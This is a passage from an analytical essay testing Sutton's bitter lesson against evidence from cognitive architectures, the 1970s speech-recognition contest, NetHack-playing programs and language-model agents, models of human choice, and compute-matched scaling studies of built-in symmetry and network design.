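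The general shape of this formula has held up better than the original constants, which vary with the training data and the design of the network. The formula covers only the initial training on text, and doesn't predict scores on particular tasks or the effects of later training by reward, which now uses a great deal of compute. Even so, before companies paid for a much larger model, the formula gave them a reason to believe it would be better.

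There seems to be no published curve that plots how much a Soar or ACT-R agent can do against the compute it receives. The closest is Dispatcher's power law, which relates the number of steps to the number of practice problems. It measures how quickly a program does one job it could already do, and Dispatcher's later results suggest the curve flattened.

The lack of a curve relating capability to compute is weaker evidence against the resource hypothesis than a flat curve would be. Researchers can easily measure progress in language models by prediction error, but nobody agreed on a measure for cognitive architectures, and perhaps nobody tried to draw the curve. Still, without one, the resource hypothesis lacks one kind of support it needs. A funder in 1995 could have learned that Soar would run faster with a hundred times more compute, but nobody had data showing that it would do more.

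### Could search, reward and larger memories have used the compute?

Supporters of the resource hypothesis can reply that this evidence is mostly about matching and chunking, and that Soar has other ways to use a large computer.

One way to use more compute is to store far more facts. Soar's rules can query its memory for facts, so an agent doesn't need a separate rule for everything it knows. But somebody has to supply those facts, as Cyc's staff did by hand. A Soar agent might use them better than Cyc did, but the difficult part would still be getting the knowledge, which takes more labour than compute. Researchers could now extract facts from a language model, but then a neural network would have done the learning.

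Reinforcement learning is a better candidate for using more compute, because an agent can practise for as long as its computer runs. In Soar, it adjusts the numbers that certain rules give to competing operators, according to the encyclopedia article *Soar (cognitive architecture)*. If an agent has 500 such rules, practice will make the 500 numbers more accurate, but once they have settled, the agent can improve only if it gets new rules that distinguish between situations more finely. With a neural network, the developer can enlarge the network and let it learn the distinctions. Chunking can create some new rules for Soar, but only from attributes already in working memory, which also limited it in the eight puzzle.

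Search is the strongest of these replies because Soar was designed around search, which can use almost any amount of compute. In the R1 experiment, Soar replaced an expert's advice with a longer search. The gains come slowly because the number of possibilities multiplies with each step ahead. With six options at every step, a hundred times more compute lets an agent look only about two and a half steps further. But chess programs face the same multiplication and still became much stronger on faster machines. Knowledge also helps search use compute well. By Doorenbos's reasoning, a single rule that always eliminates one option in six would reduce a ten-step search from about 60 million possibilities to about 10 million.

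More compute could have made Soar much better at problems that people had already described accurately, but for other problems it would first have needed a way to learn what its actions do. A chess program can search deeply because the rules of chess specify exactly what each move does and who has won. A Soar agent that plans by search also needs to predict the results of its actions, and its programmers usually had to write those predictions as rules. If they left out the fact that a full glass spills when it tips over, searching a thousand times more plans for cleaning a room would not reveal it.

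## What happened when hand-built and learned systems faced the same task?

Researchers have rarely tested cognitive architectures and neural networks on the same task, so most of the evidence so far covers only one kind of system at a time. Three cases are closer to a direct comparison: a US speech-recognition programme of the 1970s, a 2021 competition to play the computer game NetHack, and attempts to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They are natural experiments, because nobody set them up to test the bitter lesson. The hand-built and learned systems had fairly similar tasks but unequal resources, and none of the hand-built systems was a full cognitive architecture.

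### The speech contest of 1971 to 1976

Sutton's account of speech recognition, one of his four cases, begins with a competition that the US defence research agency sponsored in the 1970s. He says that many entrants used methods based on human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and that they lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, which were more statistical and did much more computation. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unseen states, such as the successive sounds in a word. Each state has a probability of producing what the microphone picks up and a probability of leading to each possible next state.

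Allen Newell chaired the group that set the programme's targets, about a decade before he helped create Soar. A system had to handle connected speech from several people, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of their sentences. In *Review of the ARPA Speech Understanding Project*, Klatt (1977) compared the systems that reached the final tests. Two of them, Hearsay-II and Harpy, came from Carnegie Mellon University. They make the best comparison because both answered requests for documents about AI, using the same 1,011 words.

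Hearsay-II divided its knowledge among separate modules. One proposed syllables, another proposed words, and another checked whether a string of words fitted the grammar. The modules communicated through a blackboard, a shared store where any of them could post a guess for the others to extend or reject. A scheduler chose which module ran next.

Harpy's builders started with a grammar, a pronunciation dictionary, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. Before Harpy had any speech to recognise, a program compiled all of this into a single network of about 15,000 states, in which every route from start to finish was a permitted sentence. To recognise a sentence, Harpy compared the recording with the states, followed the most promising routes side by side and dropped the rest, a method called beam search.

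Harpy understood 95 percent of 184 sentences from five speakers and used about 28 million computer instructions per second of speech. With the same grammar, Hearsay-II understood 91 percent of 22 sentences from one speaker and used about 85 million. The difference in accuracy means little, because one more correct sentence would have raised Hearsay-II to 95 percent, so the threefold difference in computation is more informative. Another system, HWIM, used about 500 million instructions per second of speech and understood only 44 percent of its sentences, but its task was harder because its grammar allowed about six times as many words at each point in a sentence.

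Sutton's account doesn't fit the final tests, because the winner used the least computation and people had written its grammar, pronunciations and sound rules. Its designer, Bruce Lowerre, had also left out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, so it was not quite a hidden Markov model.

The account fits an earlier stage of the programme better. James Baker, also at Carnegie Mellon, had built a system called Dragon that did use a Markov model with those probabilities. Dragon was more accurate than Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, but much slower. Lowerre studied both systems to find out which of their design choices mattered. Harpy kept Dragon's single network and saved computation by searching only part of it. Sutton is also right that statistical models trained on large collections of recordings later took over speech recognition.

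Both finalists from Carnegie Mellon contained handwritten knowledge, so Harpy's win isn't evidence that such knowledge loses. It supports the narrower lesson that knowledge took less computation to use in one uniform network, which a simple search could run through, than when it was spread across modules that had to take turns. Soar's designers also wanted a few simple mechanisms to do many jobs, so this lesson doesn't count against them.

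Hearsay-II had a general way of coordinating modules, but it was not a cognitive architecture, because its builders made it for speech rather than for all of a mind's abilities. Newell was more interested in Harpy than in Hearsay-II as a theory of the mind. In 1980 he published an attempt to recast Harpy as a set of production rules that could explain how people perceive speech.

### Handwritten programs won at NetHack in 2021

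NetHack, first released in 1987, is a single-player game in which a character explores a dungeon of about 50 levels drawn in text symbols. The player wins, or "ascends", by fetching an amulet from the bottom and escaping with it. Each game has a new dungeon, hides much of the important information from the player, and ends permanently if the character dies. Winning can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

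In 2021 researchers from Facebook AI Research and several universities ran an open contest for programs that play the game NetHack, with separate prizes for neural and symbolic entries. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 483 entrants and 631 submissions. The organisers ranked programs first by how often they won the game, but none ever did, so the ranking depended on median score. Symbolic programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, and the best entry in the neural track had about a third of that.

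The organisers of the NetHack Challenge matched the test conditions closely. Every program used the same interface, started with randomly assigned characters, and played thousands of games on the same type of machine, which had four processor cores and one graphics card. But according to the organisers' report, they set no limits on how teams designed or trained their entries. The Korean company Kakao Brain, second in the neural track, trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps on 16 graphics cards. The symbolic teams put their effort into writing code, often many thousands of lines, and nobody recorded how many hours it took. Neural teams also received working starter programs, while symbolic teams started from scratch.

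So the losing side had enough compute, at least by the standards of a competition. The organisers were surprised that the best symbolic teams often had extensive machine learning experience. Both prize-winning symbolic teams had meant to enter the neural track, but found that their symbolic methods "scaled much better". They presumably meant that another week of programming improved the score more than another week of training, which is a different kind of scaling from Sutton's.

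AutoAscend shows what the programming bought. It divides play into strategies such as exploring, fighting and emergency healing, and one strategy can interrupt another. If a monster appears during exploration, the program switches to fighting, and if the character is badly hurt it switches to healing. In a fight, it scores 34 possible actions with a handwritten formula and takes the one with the highest score. Its rules for food are simple:

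1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none, eat stored rations when hungry.
3. When fainting from hunger, pray for help, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

A person who reads the NetHack Wiki, the players' online guide, can write such rules in an afternoon, but a network that learns from its score has to discover them by accident. Praying, for example, helps only in serious trouble and only if enough time has passed since the last prayer, and the benefit shows up in the score much later. Hambro and colleagues say a main reason for the result was that symbolic teams could easily put strategies and outside facts into their programs, and that nobody knew a good way to give such facts to a neural network.

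AutoAscend is not a cognitive architecture, since it plays only NetHack and learns nothing from one game to the next. It consists almost entirely of task knowledge, which is only one layer of a working Soar program, plus a small fixed mechanism for switching between strategies. Its win is therefore evidence about handwritten rules, the part of Soar's working agents that best fits Sutton's description of methods that lose. It has little bearing on Soar's general search and learning.

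The win was also less impressive than the ranking suggests. NetHack players consider any score below 2,000 a beginner's score, and human games that end in ascension average about 7 million points. Many entrants raised their median by keeping weak characters on the first, safest levels, which earns points but cannot win the game. Most human players also score poorly, however. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) places AutoAscend in the top 15 percent of human players on a large public server by mean score, and in the top 7 percent by median.

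Published accounts differ on how far ahead it was. Hambro and colleagues report a median nearly three times that of the best neural entry, while Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the gap at over four times. The two papers probably differ on which entries count as neural. RAPH, the winner of the neural track, was a hybrid that used a neural network only when a monster was near and handwritten rules the rest of the time. Piterbarg and colleagues don't state which entry they used for their figure, but they set RAPH and Kakao Brain apart because of their hand-engineered parts, and name Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 as the best agent that learned entirely from data. (The team chose the name as a joke, and the agent is unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-5.) If that explains the difference, the gap was larger for neural entries that relied less on handwritten rules.

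### Would more data have let the networks catch up?

A defender of the bitter lesson can reply that the neural entries needed more scale. Piterbarg and colleagues tested one version of this idea. They had AutoAscend play about 110,000 games, recorded more than 3 billion actions, and trained networks to predict its next action. The networks therefore didn't have to discover good moves for themselves, which is the hardest part of learning NetHack.

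Training networks to imitate AutoAscend did not work well. When Piterbarg and colleagues increased the training set from 10 games to 100,000, the mean score levelled off at around 1,000. Enlarging the network from about 51 million adjustable settings to 99 million made it play worse. They got their best result from a smaller network, which they trained to predict both the next action and which of AutoAscend's strategies was active. This network also practised the game and learned from its own score. It averaged 1,551, while AutoAscend averaged 8,556 in the same evaluation.

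Piterbarg and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough, but they trained every network for only 48 hours on a single graphics card. That is very little compute for deep learning, so a plateau in those runs is weak evidence about what a thousand times more compute would do. A larger experiment makes the conclusion more convincing. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that Jens Tuyls and colleagues trained a much larger network to copy AutoAscend, using 115 billion of its actions. The network set a record for neural agents but still played significantly worse than AutoAscend.

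This result counts only against using scale to imitate AutoAscend. A network that copies AutoAscend is unlikely to do much better than it, so imitation could not have shown a general method overtaking handwritten rules. The recordings also contained only what a human player sees on the screen, which is less than the game's programming interface supplies. AutoAscend bases its choices on a detailed record of past events, such as when the character last prayed, and a network given only the screen and the keystrokes has to reconstruct that record.

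Sutton's essay also allows for a result like this, since he says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. By his account, the short term lasted about twenty years longer in Go than in chess. AutoAscend is unlikely to improve much as computers get faster. It would finish its games sooner, but its formula would still choose much the same actions. Its developers thought there was "huge potential" in replacing the formula with a learned one.

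### How language models compare with the 2021 winner

Language models played NetHack very badly when they had to choose every keystroke, even though they should have an advantage over the neural entrants of 2021. They learn from text that includes advice about the game, so nobody has to work out how to convert that advice into rewards or network structure.

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested 14 language models this way and found an average score of 84. They then gave the models 78 handwritten skills, such as exploring a level, picking up armour or fighting a nearby monster. Each skill is a short program that carries out many keystrokes and returns control to the model when it finishes or something unexpected happens. With skills alone, the average score rose to 318, the average depth increased from 1.2 levels to 2.9, and the cost per game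 fell by 86 percent. The average score of GPT-5, the strongest model tested, rose from 233 to 1,279.

Handwritten skills also helped models learn. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small language models with reinforcement learning, using the same number of updates whether or not the models had skills. The models that chose among skills improved their depth in the dungeon 7.2 times as much as those that chose keystrokes. Here built-in structure made learning more productive, whereas Sutton expects it to get in the way. But a training step covered more of the game when a skill carried out many keystrokes, so the comparison did not control for the amount of play.

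People wrote those skills and AutoAscend, but in *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had language models write their own skills. Each model played ten games through a coding tool that let it write and run programs. It then read the records of those games and revised a collection of notes, instructions and code, which it carried into the next ten. The model never changed, so any lasting improvement had to come from what it had written. Singh and colleagues repeated this for 40 rounds with six models.

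Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from 2,019 in the first three sets of games to 5,831 in the last five. None of the other models showed a reliable rise, and two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored lower at the end than at the start.

The table brings the averages together. The conditions differ too much for an exact ranking.

| Player | Mean score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend (2021 winner) | 8,556 | All 13 types of character |
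| Best network of Piterbarg and colleagues | 1,551 | All 13 types of character |
| GPT-5 choosing keystrokes | 233 | A different task set-up from 2021 |
| GPT-5 choosing among handwritten skills | 1,279 | A different task set-up from 2021 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, first three sets of games | 2,019 | Dwarf Valkyrie only, with an expert guide |
| Claude Opus 5.5, last five sets of games | 5,831 | Dwarf Valkyrie only, with an expert guide |
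| Claude Opus 5, last five sets of games | About 1,900 | Dwarf Valkyrie only, with an expert guide |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, last five sets of games | About 420 | Dwarf Valkyrie only, with an expert guide |

Claude Opus 5.5 seems to come within a third of AutoAscend's mean score, but it always played a Valkyrie, a strong fighter, while AutoAscend's mean includes weak characters such as the Tourist. *Katakomba* (2023) reports that AutoAscend's median score with human Valkyries was 11,402.5, about twice Claude Opus 5.5's mean. The gap in typical games is probably larger, because a few very high scores usually pull the mean in NetHack well above the median.

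The handwritten program from 2021 still had a higher average score than the agents that Singh and colleagues tested in 2026. The best results could give the opposite impression, but Claude Opus 5.5's scores varied widely. After its early improvement, it averaged 16,689 in one set of ten games and 3,518 in another. After ten rounds of revision it averaged 9,015, with 69 percent of the points coming from three of the ten games.

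These tests may also understate what language models can do. Singh and colleagues stopped each game after two hours, and in the set that averaged 9,015, Claude Opus 5.5 took about 3,600 actions per game, compared with about 28,000 in AutoAscend's median game. Claude Fable 5, which did best in their chess tests, did not play NetHack. A closer repeat of the 2021 contest would have a language model write a complete program that then plays alone, as one task in *EdgeBench* (2026) requires.

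The code that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote has a lot in common with AutoAscend. By the tenth round, the model had about 2,700 lines of tools, including a controller that blocks risky actions. In an early game, the model bypassed the controller and prayed at the wrong time, and its character died. It then added a rule to pray only through the controller, much like a rule written for AutoAscend five years earlier. So a model produced by a general learning method and trained mostly on text wrote explicit rules because they were a good way to play the game. This suggests that symbolic rules can be useful even if writing them by hand is a poor long-run strategy.

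Writing more rules did not by itself improve play. By the tenth round, Claude Opus 5 had written three times as much code as Claude Opus 5.5 but scored about a fifth as much. Claude Opus 5.5 also coped better when its code failed. In one game, its route planner and GPT-5.6 Sol's both missed the way through an open door, which looks like a piece of wall on NetHack's text screen. GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that the level had no way out, while Claude Opus 5.5 stopped using its planner and reached the other side with one of the game's ordinary travel commands. Handwritten programs usually fail in situations nobody foresaw, but here a learned system could work around the failure.

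Claude Opus 5.5 had human help too, including an expert guide to the game, but no person wrote its controller. It had made most of its improvement by the eleventh round, and the play and revision up to that point cost about $1,070. Teams in the 2021 contest had up to five months to write and test their programs. If handwritten rules win mainly because people are willing to work for months on one game, a system that can write passable rules for any game at this price is a serious alternative, even while its scores are lower.

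### Predicting what people will choose

ACT-R is mainly a psychological model, so the fairest way to compare it with other models is to test which best predicts what people do. Predicting human behavior is also the task for which designers have the best reason to build in a theory of the mind.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran such a contest on choices between gambles. A typical problem asks whether someone would prefer a small sum for certain or a chance of a larger one. They collected people's answers to nearly 10,000 of these problems, far more than any earlier study, and compared models that differed in how much psychological theory they contained:

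- **Expected utility theory** is tightly constrained. It multiplies the value a person places on each outcome by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The data determine only how value grows with money.
- **Prospect theory** is a little freer, because it also lets people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are.
- **An unconstrained neural network** takes in all the numbers in both gambles and can learn any relationship between them and the choice.

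The models' ranking depended on the amount of training data. When Peterson and colleagues trained them on a small share of the problems, the constrained theories predicted best because they had little left to learn. As the data grew, those theories stopped improving and the less constrained models overtook them. With all the data, a network predicted best by letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered, a dependence the classical theories rule out.

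This is the best-matched of the three contests, since every model learned from the same choices and faced the same test. It also shows most clearly the pattern Sutton describes, in which built-in knowledge helps at first but progress then plateaus. Here, though, data was scarce, not compute. Earlier datasets contained at most a few hundred problems, so it was sensible for psychologists to prefer the constrained theories.

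The classical theories were too simple, but much of their structure was still useful. Peterson and colleagues used the large data set to find a new model that combines several versions of these theories, with a network that chooses the mixture for each problem. It predicted almost as well as the unconstrained network and was much easier to interpret.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) covered much more of psychology in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They shared Newell's goal of a unified theory of cognition, but pursued it by taking a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and training it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts covered more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices, in tasks that included gambling, memory, learning and planning. The researchers called the resulting model Centaur.

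Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a single network, on participants whose choices were not in its training data, and compared it with 14 established cognitive models. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the models designed for that kind of task. It also did well when the researchers changed the cover story or the structure of a familiar task.

But the comparison favored Centaur. It started from a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text, while the cognitive models had only data from the experiments. Binz and colleagues also fitted each cognitive model with the same settings for every participant, though psychologists often fit such models to one person at a time. Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adjust its predictions to that person. None of the 14 cognitive models was an ACT-R or Soar model, so the comparison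 included no cognitive architecture.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks*, tested the source of this accuracy by removing the task description and leaving the record of the person's earlier choices. Centaur still predicted well. A model can do this without understanding the problem the person is trying to solve, for instance by using the person's tendency to repeat their last choice. Such habits are a real part of behaviour, so the predictions are still correct, but they are weaker evidence that Centaur captures how people think.

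*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in Centaur. The model predicts a person's next choice well when it is given that person's real earlier choices. When it had to play through a whole experiment by itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Researchers who want to use it as a substitute for human participants need it to simulate whole experiments well.

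Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is a model without a theory. In their tests, it could recall 256 digits on a standard short-term memory task, where people can usually repeat about seven. It would also give reaction times of one millisecond, which no human nervous system could achieve. Centaur had learned what people tend to choose in the experiments it was trained on, but not the limits that make them choose that way.

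ACT-R has such limits by design, including memories that fade. An ACT-R model would fail to recall 256 digits after one hearing, even if its designers had never shown it data from a digit-memory experiment.

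## Does built-in structure still help when compute is matched?

The speech, NetHack and psychology contests compared systems that differed in many ways at once, including their budgets and development effort. A matched comparison can better isolate the effect of a design by giving two systems the same task and the same amount of a stated resource, such as compute. In the cleanest versions, two neural networks differ mainly in one piece of built-in structure. These experiments can test a central part of the bitter lesson, that the benefit of built-in structure fades as compute grows.

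### How to read two scaling curves

A single matched test gives only one point on each system's scaling curve, so it can't show whether a benefit fades. Researchers therefore repeat the test at many budgets. The error of a neural network often falls as a power law, as it does for language models:

error = F / C^g

C is the amount of compute, F is the error at one unit of compute, and g is the slope, which determines how fast the error falls. Multiplying compute by ten divides the error by 10^g.

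Built-in structure can change F, g or both. If it lowers only F, it reduces error by the same ratio at every compute budget. If it raises g, its advantage grows with compute. If it lowers both, the structured network has lower error at first but higher error later, which is the pattern Sutton describes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a structured network has F = 1 and g = 0.1, and a more general one has F = 2 and g = 0.2.

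| Compute | Error of the structured network | Error of the general network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The curves cross where 1/C^0.1 = 2/C^0.2, which gives C^0.1 = 2, so C is 2^10, or 1,024. A researcher limited to 32 units of compute would find that the structured network had lower error in every test. The only sign of the coming crossover would be that the general network's error had fallen from 2 times the structured network's to 1.4 times.

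The crossing point is very sensitive to the slopes. If the general network's slope were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the curves would cross at about a million units instead of about a thousand. Predictions of a distant crossover are therefore unreliable unless researchers have measured both slopes very precisely.

### What studies up to 2024 found

Early studies found varied patterns. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten network designs on the same English text, at sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion adjustable settings. At small sizes, several designs did about as well as the standard transformer, the network behind most language models, but they fell behind as they grew. One of these used convolutions, which combine each word only with its near neighbours. Its smallest version had a prediction error of 2.50, against 2.47 for the smallest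 transformer. At the largest size, its error was 1.75, against 1.49 for the transformer. The last near-doubling of compute reduced the convolutional network's error by only 0.01.

This looks like Sutton's pattern, because convolution assumes that nearby words matter most, while a transformer can connect any two words directly. But the Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, had the same problem. It started slightly ahead of the standard transformer and ended behind it, even with a little more compute. So search, one of Sutton's two general methods, can also produce a design that looks good when small but scales less well.

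Convolution did much better with images. Many researchers believed that vision transformers, which have less built-in structure, would beat convolutional networks once both had enough data. Smith, Brock and colleagues tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) by training convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. One of their largest reached 90.3 percent accuracy on the ImageNet test after about 110,000 core-hours of initial training on Google's TPU chips. A vision transformer had scored 90.2 percent, and they estimated it would have needed 120,000 core-hours on the same chips. They took the transformer's score from an earlier paper, so the match is only approximate.

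Smith and colleagues concluded that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. Their result also counts against Sutton's stronger claim that built-in structure holds back progress, since convolution did no visible harm even with 4 billion training images.

Differences between designs can also shrink as data grows. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compares activity in vision networks with activity in the visual areas of primate brains. Fully convolutional networks strongly resembled the brain data even before training. Networks with less structure needed more data to reach the same level, but large datasets eventually evened out the differences. More data similarly changed the ranking of models of human choice.

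The cleanest of these earlier experiments was about symmetry. If someone rotates a scene of colliding blocks, the outcome rotates with it. An equivariant network has this property built in, while an ordinary network has to learn it from examples. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one. They simulated 400,000 scenes of three to ten rigid objects moving and colliding, and trained both networks to predict where the objects would be a moment later.

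The equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary one at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 calculations. The fitted curves were:

- **Ordinary transformer:** error = 1.03 / C^0.268
- **Equivariant transformer:** error = 0.14 / C^0.236

The ordinary transformer would need about 13 times more compute to halve its error, so this head start saves a lot of compute. Taken literally, the two formulas give curves that cross at around 10^27 calculations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. But the uncertainty ranges for the two slopes overlap almost completely, so the results are also compatible with curves that never cross. The safest reading is that building in symmetry gave a roughly constant head start over the range tested.

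The advantage would be smaller if measured in training time. The equivariant network used its hardware less efficiently, and two networks that performed the same number of calculations could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. This is a small-scale example of Hooker's hardware lottery, and it could cancel much of the 13-fold saving.

Brehmer and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With few examples, the equivariant network was far better, but the ordinary one caught up when they trained it for thousands of passes on randomly transformed copies of the scenes. An ordinary network could therefore learn the symmetry, but only because people already knew about it and built it into the training data instead of the network's design.

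### Symmetry in molecular simulation

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found a case in which built-in structure became more useful with scale. Chemists often need to know a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Quantum calculations can supply both but are slow, so researchers train networks to approximate them. The study compared four such networks, using up to 34 million training examples.

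The table lists the networks roughly in order of how much geometry their designers built in. The error values come from the fitted curves. A petaFLOP is a million billion calculations.

| Network | Built-in geometry | Error at 1 petaFLOP | Error at 100 petaFLOPs | Fall in error with 10 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.93 | 0.48 | 28% |
| EGNN | Directions, stored as vectors | 0.78 | 0.35 | 33% |
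| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.49 | 0.15 | 44% |
| eSEN | More complex directional patterns | 0.70 | 0.11 | 60% |

The eSEN network starts behind GemNet-OC and overtakes it at about 12 petaFLOPs. This is the opposite of the crossover the bitter lesson predicts, because the network with the most elaborate built-in symmetry pulled ahead as compute increased. The slopes differed in the same way when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical graphics cards, so slow hardware performance did not cancel the benefit of built-in symmetry.

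They also tried to teach symmetry to the unconstrained network by penalising it for wrong predictions on rotated molecules. This took about six times as much compute per example and did not change the slope of the compute curve. In this experiment, training with a penalty did not reproduce the benefit of building the symmetry into the design.

The four networks differ in more than their symmetry, so the table alone doesn't prove that symmetry caused the steeper slopes. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh provide better evidence by varying eSEN alone. Its slope improved when they let it represent more complex directional patterns. But their largest networks had to fit in the memory of a single graphics card, and they left out the most obvious general competitor, plain transformers, which became unstable in training.

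Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested that competitor in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They trained an unmodified transformer on data from the same large collection of molecules, OMol25, giving it the type and position of each atom and overall properties such as electric charge. With a billion parameters, it was competitive with eSEN on some measures of accuracy when both had the same training data and compute.

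The transformer had also learned some of the physics that designers usually put in by hand. Physics-based networks often ignore atoms beyond a fixed distance. In the transformer's early layers, attention to other atoms dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), about where designers set this cutoff. Later layers attended to more distant atoms when an atom had few close neighbours, which a fixed cutoff does not allow. This is good evidence for Sutton's advice to let systems discover such patterns for themselves.

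The two studies are compatible, because similar performance at one compute budget doesn't show which network improves faster as compute grows. If plain transformers scaled like the unconstrained network in the table, eSEN would outperform them at larger budgets. But the unconstrained network passes information between atoms differently, and the transformer was still improving at a billion parameters. So neither approach is clearly better yet for molecular simulation. These results do show, however, that the benefit of built-in structure doesn't always fade as compute grows.

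### The dispute over triangles in protein folding

Protein folding offers evidence from larger systems, though it is less controlled. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape, stores a record for every pair of amino acids. It repeatedly updates these records in triangles, revising the record for A and B using those for A and C and for B and C, for every possible C. This builds in geometry, since the three distances have to be consistent with one another. The updates take a lot of computation because the work grows with the cube of the protein's length, so a protein twice as long takes eight times as much.

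*SimpleFold* (2025) describes a folding model that drops the pair records and the triangles and uses standard transformer blocks. The model has a larger network and more training data than earlier folding models, so its success shows that triangles aren't necessary, but not that they are useless at equal compute. *SeedFold* (2025) instead keeps the triangles and increases capacity by storing more numbers for each pair. Its developers consider the amount stored per pair the main bottleneck.

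The triangles were still in use in November 2026. Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026), in *Triangles Are All You Need*, call them core operations in models of protein structure and offer a more efficient version, whose computation grows only slightly faster than the square of the protein's length. For a protein of 1,000 amino acids, that means roughly 100 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. Sutton warned that built-in knowledge makes it harder to apply more computation, and the amount of computation the triangles require supports his warning. But these engineers kept the structure and reduced the computation it needs.

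### When a better design gains more from scale

Estimates based on historical language models suggest that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which changes were responsible by removing improvements from a modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two each, and all those tested saved less than a factor of ten combined. As compute increased, error fell at almost the same rate in a modern transformer as in an older one without four of the later improvements, so those four saved a roughly constant factor of compute.

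By contrast, switching from an LSTM to a transformer saved more compute as the target got harder. An LSTM is an older network that processes text one word at a time and stores information about earlier words in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can access each earlier word directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 2023 compute budgets and estimated that switching to even an early transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

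That estimate is far less certain than the measurements. The researchers' largest networks had only about 29 million parameters, and they found very little earlier work on how best to scale an LSTM, so more careful tuning might narrow the gap. The direction of the result is more convincing because an earlier study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers.

People designed both the LSTM and the transformer, and the choice between them mattered more as compute grew. That contradicts the idea that design becomes unimportant with enough scale. But the better design, the transformer, removed a restriction, which fits Sutton's preference for general methods. Both readings are reasonable because the two networks have different kinds of structure, and it is hard to say that one simply has less.

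Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a design whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in small tests. It might even do worse than its rivals at first. Nobody could therefore have judged from Soar's performance on the computers of 1990 how quickly it would improve with scale.

### Szepesvári's objection

The reinforcement-learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári argued in 2020 that "more data and less structure wins" is a fallacy. According to the summary of his argument in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022), every learning system has structure, for example in its network design and in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the settings to reduce error. He argues that the belief that less structure wins comes from the history of AI, which is still too short to establish it. Szepesvári thinks the actual bitter lesson is that we can't predict what will work.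 Since nobody can try everything, he thinks researchers should pursue a mixture of approaches and study structure instead of hoping to do without it.

Brehmer and colleagues compared a network that had a great deal of built-in structure with one that had slightly more. They admit that even their ordinary transformer had substantial built-in assumptions. It treated the pieces of a scene as an unordered set, and both networks had a final step that kept each object rigid.

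But Sutton never asked for systems without structure, so Szepesvári's argument doesn't refute him. He can accept that every system has some structure and still claim that systems with less of it do better in the long run. The argument is stronger against people who treat the lesson as a reason to stop thinking about design. The large gap between LSTMs and transformers shows how much they could lose by doing so.

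Li also reports a complaint from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wants to count the human ingenuity that goes into a solution among the resources it requires. Matched comparisons give two networks the same compute but don't count the years people spent inventing each one. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling adds that data and computation aren't free for a robot, so fairly general built-in structure is worth having because it lets the robot learn from fewer examples. This is a good practical argument for structure, but it doesn't conflict with Sutton's claim about the long run.

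The results so far suggest that whether a built-in assumption is true matters more than how much structure is built in. Rotating an isolated molecule doesn't change its energy, so more data will never contradict a network with that symmetry built in. The assumption that only nearby words matter is useful but false, so a network limited by it will eventually fail on some sentences. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in simulating quantum fields are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning, but that it works on them once researchers enforce the symmetries. This is an expert's impression rather than a compute-matched comparison, but it fits the same explanation.

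### How far the results carry over to Soar

None of these studies tested a cognitive architecture, and their results apply only partly to Soar. When a developer builds symmetry into a network, end-to-end training still adjusts all the network's parameters together to reduce the final error, so the rest of the network can adapt to the built-in part and partly make up for its faults.

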